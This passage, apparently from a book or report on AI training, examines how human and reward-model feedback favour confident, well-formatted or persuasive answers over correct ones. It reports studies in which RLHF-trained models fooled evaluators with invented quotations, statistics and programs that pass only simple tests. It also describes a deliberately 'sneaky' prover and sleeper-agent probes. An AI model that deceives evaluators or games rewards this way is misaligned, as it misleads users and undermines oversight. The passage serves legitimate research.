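OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, OpenAI had promised users a choice of personalities. One of the later options was the Nerdy personality, whose reward favoured goblins.

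### Is style part of quality?

This section has so far treated a vote for formatting or warmth as an error, but users may simply like these things. A list is easier to scan than a dense paragraph, and a friendly reply is more pleasant than a curt one. LMSYS accepted that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it contains. If an answer's purpose is to satisfy its reader, a ranking that removes the effect of style leaves out part of what makes the answer good.

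The objection is right about voters' preferences but not about their beliefs. One voter may choose the answer with headings because headings help them find what they need. Another may cast the same vote because the headings make the answer look like the work of someone who knows the subject, and only this second voter can be mistaken about what they are getting.

Suppose that voters can see an answer's format but cannot check its accuracy. The advantage of a formatted answer is then

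γ = v + b

where v is how much voters like the formatting itself and b is the credit they give it for the accuracy they expect to come with it. Votes reveal only the sum. Say that γ is 0.3, made up of 0.1 for liking and 0.2 for expected accuracy. If formatted answers are in fact no more accurate than plain ones, a fair ranking would remove 0.2. The ordinary ranking removes nothing and the style-controlled one removes all 0.3. If formatted answers really are more accurate by as much as voters expect, a fair ranking would remove nothing.

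Separating the two would take an experiment. Researchers could show people two versions of an answer, tell them the content is identical, and ask which they would rather read. Any remaining preference is a matter of taste. Researchers could then ask other people, who don't know the content is identical, which version is more likely to be correct. Arena's votes cannot separate the two because each voter makes a single overall choice.

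The evidence suggests that taste is only part of the explanation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Few people would knowingly prefer a false answer to a brief one. Some judges probably missed the errors, although others may have noticed them and thought them minor.

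The appeal to taste is even less convincing when a model does the judging. GPT-4's preferences matter only as a stand-in for people's, and people's votes showed no preference for the emojis that GPT-4 favoured. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models had been trained.

A user who prefers a warm correction to a cold one is not mistaken about anything. Praise for a business plan is different because it also makes a claim about the plan. If the model would have praised any plan, its praise carries no information, and a user who relies on it has a false belief about their prospects.

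Some users may enjoy praise they know is automatic. This praise doesn't mislead them, but it may still harm them if it encourages them to act on impulse. A thumbs-up records only how they felt when they clicked. OpenAI's first account proposes giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when people later regret advice they once liked, but not when they never find out that an answer was wrong.

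## Confident tone: why certainty is believed and then trained in

People who can't check an answer often judge it by how confident it sounds, which is sensible when they and the speaker share goals. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested this habit in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* by having people match a computer-made likeness of a suspect to one of nine photographs. In a pilot study, people with a good likeness picked the intended face 73% of the time and were 71% confident when they did. People with a poor likeness nearly always picked other faces, and their confidence averaged 38%. In the main experiments, when only one member of a pair had a good likeness, that member tended to be more confident and to persuade the other when they conferred.

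Trusting confident speakers works if their confidence rises with their knowledge and speaker and listener want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues give the counterexample of a used-car dealer, who may know more than the customer but also wants to sell the car. A similar problem arises with a policy trained on evaluators' scores, because a confident wrong answer can score well.

### Calibration and discrimination

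A speaker is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* points out that calibration is a better guide to credibility than confidence itself. Take three invented advisers who each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Adviser | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
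|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 points | 0.74 |
| B | 90% on every answer | 20 points | 0.50 |
| C | 70% on every answer | 0 points | 0.50 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adviser C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to double-check.

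People do not fully use this kind of information even when they have it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* by Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. They relied more on some advisers than on others, but often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to its individual answers. This happened even when the researchers described each adviser's accuracy and confidence, so a warning that a chatbot is overconfident may not be enough.

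### What readers miss in an assertive answer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
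|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers look the most accurate in the crowdworkers' figures but the least accurate in the researchers' figures. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The crowdworkers' shortfall on assertive answers is much larger than that. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

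Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although this may be because good answers come across as more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models' training differed in other ways.

A model's wording may not convey useful information the model has about its own errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation. The models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing.

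Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own probability. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few knew the subject well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

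Readers also treat an unhedged statement as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of hedged answers.

In another version of the task, people got feedback after each of 50 questions. When the AI's wording always matched its accuracy, they chose correctly 97% of the time. Other groups saw five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds. People whose misleading answers were hedged but right recovered fully, choosing correctly in 98% of the well-calibrated rounds. People whose misleading answers were confident but wrong reached only 86%. Each group had just 25 people, but the result suggests that early overconfidence does more lasting harm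 than early caution.

Hedges help only if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study that put hedges on only the turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones changed little. When hedges were instead based on the system's estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them landed on errors. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for correct turns that the system hedged by mistake, and from 57% to 41% for the errors it caught. The differences in this second condition were not statistically significant, so they give only a rough idea of how much misplaced hedges reduce acceptance of correct turns.

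### How reward models treat hedging

Zhou and colleagues looked for the origin of overconfidence in public datasets of human preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Annotators therefore seem to have disliked expressions of doubt rather than favored emphatic certainty.

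A reward model trained on such data had the same preferences, but stronger. On average, it gave plain openings a score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", −1.86. The test responses stopped before the answer, so these scores could not reflect accuracy.

Evaluators have some reason to mark hedged answers down. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But a policy can avoid the penalty by dropping the hedge and keeping the same answer. Confident wording then becomes a sensory trap, as padding does, because the reader loses a warning and the answer is no more accurate.

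In a related test, Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) attached confidence scores to pairs of identical answers. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, whether the answer was good or bad.

More recent reward models still penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a leading benchmark. Hedging the correct answer made the models choose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The oldest model had the smallest penalty, 9.4 points, but its accuracy on these questions was often close to chance, so it had less room to fall.

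The same researchers also compared a wrong answer with a hedged copy of itself. The hedged copy lost more often than it won in 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, though it should win because it at least gives the reader some warning. On grade-school maths, the top reward model on the benchmark scored the hedged copy higher only 0.7% of the time. Careful selection of training data had reduced these models' preference for long answers, but evidently not their bias against hedging. Hedges also add words, so a penalty on length can make a policy even more overconfident.

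Leading chatbots now vary widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. Two models did better than the human tester, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

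Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates makes overconfidence more likely, because this favours problems it had overrated. None of these studies can show how much of the overconfidence came from reward models, because they tested finished products rather than stages of training.

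### Making false confidence costly

If training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, stated confidence has no effect on the reward. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, nothing in such a reward discourages a confident error. A scoring rule can supply the missing cost. The best known is the Brier score,

(c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For an answer with a true probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

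p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c equals p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Suppose that a model has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
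| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

Claiming 95% instead of 70% lowers the penalty by about 0.09 when the answer is right and raises it by about 0.41 when it is wrong. The answer is right more than twice as often as it is wrong, but the reduction is too small to offset the increase.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) puts this penalty into a training method called RLCR, which pays

R = z − (c − z)²

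The expected reward is p² − (c − p)². An honest model earns p², so it still gains by being right more often. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users who require different levels of certainty before acting on an answer.

Not every proper scoring rule is safe to use this way. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest model would average a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of −0.19. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty can never exceed 1. In the same situation, an honest model would average 0.25 under RLCR.

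### Results of training for calibration

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR improves accuracy and calibration together. *SanSi* (2026) used a reward that subtracts the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, which on average pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. In three runs, calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was about the same, so the overall gain was modest.

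Leng and colleagues had earlier tried two repairs that don't require an answer key. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that people preferred and low confidence on answers they rejected. With Llama 3 8B, it cut calibration error on grade-school maths by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The other scores the answer without its confidence statement, then adjusts the score:

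r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the bare answer, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence. If the model claimed 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. Both repairs tie confidence to what evaluators like, so an answer that fools the evaluator also earns a bonus for being confident.

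A model can learn only from the confidence levels it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises this problem for methods like RLCR. If a model always claims 95%, training cannot reward it for saying 60%. Similarly, Reflection could not reward Beam for admitting ignorance until it had taught Beam to do so.

Calibration can also be rewarded without the Brier score. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the Brier score with rewards based on how many questions a model can answer within a set error tolerance. Removing the Brier score made little difference or even helped.

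Models can also learn to hedge too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, limits uncertain phrases to discourage models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically. Longer descriptions may contain more of these phrases, and each one over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%. The Brier score needs no separate rule because it already penalises a model for claiming 50% when it is right 70% of the time.

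### Punishing bluffers, and what the evaluator must check

In some animals, punishment keeps displays honest. Among female paper wasps (*Polistes dominula*), the more aggressive ones have more broken-up facial markings. Researchers can turn a less aggressive wasp into a bluffer by altering its face. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* cites such experiments as evidence that punishment by other wasps may keep the markings reliable. Bluffing is risky because wasps settle their rank by fighting, which tests whether a wasp is as aggressive as its face indicates.

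In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, researchers altered the facial stripe that a cooperative fish uses as a signal. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. Other fish thus punished mismatches in both directions, much as the Brier score penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence.

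A penalty for being wrong meets Zahavi's condition that a display must burden weak senders more than strong ones. Under a squared-error penalty, if a model is right with probability p but claims 95% confidence, its expected penalty is (0.95 − p)² higher than if it had reported p. The increase is zero for a model that is right 95% of the time and about 0.20 for one that is right half the time. Padding an answer does not burden weak models more than strong ones in this way.

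The penalty has to outweigh whatever the evaluator still pays for a confident tone. As an illustration, suppose that an evaluator adds a bonus of b × c for confidence and applies the Brier penalty to a random share q of answers. The model's expected reward then depends on its confidence through

bc − q(c − p)²

which is highest at c = p + b/(2q), up to the limit of 100%. With a bonus of 0.1 and a check on every answer, a model that is right 70% of the time does best by claiming 75%. If the evaluator checks only a quarter of the answers, it does best by claiming 90%. If the policy can tell which answers will be checked, it has no reason to be honest about the rest.

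The evaluator must also be able to judge whether an answer is right without being swayed by its tone. Otherwise, the penalty trains the model to predict the evaluator's verdict. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked only 2.2% of assertive answers as factually wrong, while the researchers put the figure at 24.6%. If the crowdworkers' verdicts decided z, a model could score best by claiming about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 75% of the time. Answer keys avoid this problem for maths and trivia, but most requests for advice have no answer key.

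Finally, the evaluator has to be able to measure the confidence it penalises, which is easy with a number and harder with prose. If the penalty applies only to the number, a policy could state 60% and still write the explanation in a tone of complete certainty.

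## Human checkers who approved more wrong answers after training

Evaluators who distrust a confident tone can check the evidence an answer gives or, if the answer is a program, run it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF also helps wrong answers pass these checks. They call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" because no developer wanted it. The model gets better at convincing people that it is right without being right more often.

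Most earlier studies had shown policies exploiting a reward model. This exploitation is less serious if a person reading the answer can tell that it is bad. Wen and colleagues therefore separately measured the training reward, true correctness, and the verdicts of people who had no part in the training.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer choices to the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people without a time limit had established the right answer. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

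The researchers trained policies against three rewards:

- For the reading task, a task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 human judgements of answers and their arguments.
- Also for the reading task, a general reward model learned from about 38,700 Chatbot Arena votes.
- For the programming task, a program earned 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The researchers based the programming reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

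### The evaluators and their verdicts

Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then used a trial round to drop those who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. The 35 who remained for the reading task were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 who remained for the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well.

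Readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Evaluators rated the chance that each answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $4 for a correct one at 75% confidence. They earned $2 for saying they were unsure or for a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence. The programmers' payments were not a proper scoring rule, because a programmer who thought a program had an even chance of being correct would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted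 to discourage unsure answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

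Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop under the general reward. After training on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each reward, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% in programming. There were only ten programmers, and the average increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

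### Evidence, consistency and simple tests

Someone who can quote a passage in support of an answer has usually read it, which makes the answer more likely to be right. The model invented quotations before and after training, but the earlier ones were sometimes nonsense or irrelevant, while the later ones fitted the answer. The trained model supported one wrong answer, about open-access journals, with invented statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also picked out real lines that seemed to support a wrong answer, so looking up a quotation was not a reliable check.

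Consistency is also a fair sign of correctness, because an argument for a false answer tends to run into facts that don't fit. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model stuck to its answer, and the only flaw in some of its arguments was a subtle mistake about cause and effect.

Passing a few simple tests is a good sign that a program is correct if the programmer was trying to solve the whole problem, because easy and hard cases usually depend on the same logic. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests weren't used in training. One wrong program passed four such tests and completely convinced its evaluator, but it passed only 26.8% of the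 problem's full test set.

Training can make such tests much less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of programs are correct and all of these pass the simple tests, along with 20% of the wrong ones. A program that passes then has a 68% chance of being correct (0.30/0.44). If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 70%, that chance drops to 38% (0.30/0.79), even though 30% of programs are still correct.

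Invented evidence and programs that only pass simple tests are therefore sensory traps, like padding.

The trained model's code also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators could often find the mistake in a clearly organised program by reading it, but when they couldn't follow the logic, they fell back on simple tests, which were a weaker check. Unreadable code therefore made mistakes harder to catch, even though evaluators don't take it as a sign of quality. The reward did not depend on readability, so the change may have been a hitchhiking trait.

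### Training on true correctness, and a detector that failed

To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only right answers, or programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards.

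On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. On reading questions, the model's arguments were mostly unconvincing because the reward depended only on the answer. Many evaluators said they were unsure. Rewarding correctness avoided most of the persuasion but did not teach the model to explain right answers so that people could recognise them as right.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built a probe, a simple classifier of this activity, to catch a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. The probe compares the model's activity when it answers yes and no to questions such as whether it is a helpful AI. It then measures how much more the activity on a new program resembles one than the other. Its discrimination score on the sleeper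 agent was 99.3%, where 50% is chance. An improved version did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

A likely reason is that the trigger switches the sleeper agent between two modes. A model that has learned to write programs that pass simple tests has no such switch and may not represent its mistakes as mistakes. Another kind of detector might still work, but success at detecting planted deception is poor evidence that it would.

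### What the policy and the reward model could not see

Both starting models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. Larger models given the same training might become more accurate, more persuasive or both, and the study can't show which.

The time limits were also tight. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour, so three minutes was enough to look up a detail but not to read the passage. People with no time limit can find the right answers, which is how the dataset's creators established them. But much of the feedback developers rely on is even more rushed. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced raters may spend only a minute on their feedback.

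Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had planned to build on the study, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They used the published code to rerun the reading experiment with the general reward model. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers.

They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. Usually, the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. Wen and colleagues' paper had mentioned neither restriction.

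Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it ended at about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the slight fall in the original study depended on the older model or its prompts.

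Wen and colleagues said in a reply printed with the critique's forum version that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that a reward model that never sees the article simulates the position of people with too little time to check a long one. They also said that shortened inputs are common in open-source training software and that they had neither prompted nor explicitly rewarded deception.

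This reply is more convincing as a defense of withholding the passage from the reward model than from the policy. Evaluators who don't check the source are a realistic problem, but developers have no reason to hide a passage from the model that must answer questions about it. The reading results are good evidence that training can teach a policy to persuade people when it has no way to earn reward by being right, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where it often can. A reader commenting on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an earlier posting of the critique, points out that other papers often cite the study as a natural example of misalignment.

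Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. If approval of wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, approved wrong answers would fall from 24% of all answers (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702). The model would mislead people less often, but they would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain why programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect on evaluators.

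However, a developer with 34 tests per problem would not normally train on only two of them. The result is most relevant to tasks where only a few simple checks are available, not a full set of tests.

### Training a model for a weaker checker

The control run had produced correct answers with unconvincing arguments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied a similar problem with grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from a less heavily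 trained model.

To address this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to convince a weaker one. A small verifier, typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The larger model, called the prover, is trained either to be "helpful", writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or to be "sneaky", writing incorrect solutions that it accepts.

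Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is then

| Role | V above 0, correct solution | V above 0, wrong solution | V at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +V | −V | −1 |
| Sneaky | −V | +V | −1 |

A correct solution that scores 0.6 above average adds 0.6 to the helpful prover's reward and subtracts the same amount from the sneaky prover's. After each round, the sneaky prover's solutions go into the training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. Clear working that still scores well with such a verifier is a signal rather than a sensory trap, because the verifier adapts too.

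To find out whether people benefited, the researchers gave 75 evaluators up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The evaluators became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising because only small language models had acted as verifiers during training.

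The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. One late solution divides 1,150 square feet by 400 to find how many gallons of paint some rooms need. It gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. In a pilot study, ten evaluators became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy.

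Retraining the verifier may not be enough. In a comparison run without roles, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF, and each new verifier was trained on earlier solutions. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. These human results come from the same flawed pilot.

A verifier can also go back to judging by style. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so if the two roles write differently, the verifier can score well by recognising the role instead of checking the maths. In the first round, a very small classifier learned to tell the roles apart almost perfectly, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance. Under another reward, which put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier, the roles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did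 not become steadily harder to fool.

The verifier's size matters too. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and people found the solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

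### The cost of checkable answers

Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy that comes with clearer solutions a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the original method and 80% for training on correctness alone. One possible cause is that the model has to use the same text both to work out the answer and to prove it to someone else.

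Kim and Lee trained one model, a solver, only for correctness and a second, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a weak verifier without changing the answer. Accuracy on the test problems was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a version of the original method. This difference may overstate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the original method's prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

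The translator could create a version of the problem that Wen and colleagues studied, because 43% of the solver's answers were wrong and making them more convincing would leave people worse off. Its reward therefore falls when it presents a wrong answer convincingly. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so their results don't show whether this protects human readers.

Other researchers question how much a weaker checker can guarantee. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the kind of game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step of a solution can look coherent even when the text skips reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that people can misjudge a check even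 when it is laid out for them, and that an honest model may not answer a fair question adequately.

Prover-verifier training also needs problems with known answers. Wen and colleagues had such problems, and when they rewarded correctness directly, most of the effect they had found disappeared. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on a wide range of problems with known answers would keep writing checkable solutions to problems without them, but they trained on one set of grade-school maths questions and did not test this.

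## Reward models rebuilt to ignore style

Most requests have no answer key, so developers still depend on reward models to judge answers. Several groups have tried to build reward models that ignore length, formatting and tone. To know whether they have succeeded, they need to measure how much each feature affects the score.

### Editing one feature at a time

Long and short answers differ in more than length, so comparing their average scores doesn't isolate the effect of length. Researchers therefore change one feature of an answer, keep its content the same, and score both versions, much as Andersson altered the length of widowbirds' tails.

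A language model usually does the editing, and it often changes more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews. They measured whether a reward model responds to a review's first letter being a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos as well. One review received these scores:

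| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewritten versions correctly shows that it has no effect. Reber and colleagues average this second difference over many answers. Their estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the simpler methods became less accurate.

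Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. These conditions may not be necessary. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The longer and shorter versions would then still differ in content.

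On real reward models, the double rewrite showed a much smaller effect of length than comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement. That seems too strong, since Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote both versions and still found a preference for verbose answers. They also tested structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and overall the exaggerated version won more than 60% of the time. But the double rewrite did show that one reward model designed to correct another's length bias had improved less than the averages suggested, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

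### Searching for unknown biases

An editing test requires someone to think of the feature first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to do this part as well. Their search runs separately on each of 20 topics:

1. Several models answer questions on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores and proposes features that might explain high scores. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't just list the well-known ones.
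3. Another model edits answers to add or remove each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, picks the better one.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks for variations on them and repeats the test.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the judge usually prefers the version without it. The researchers ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They found 17 candidates across seven topics, and 10 of them held up on new questions.

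The oddest find was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. It began with a typo in one of the sampled answers:

| Round | Proposed feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
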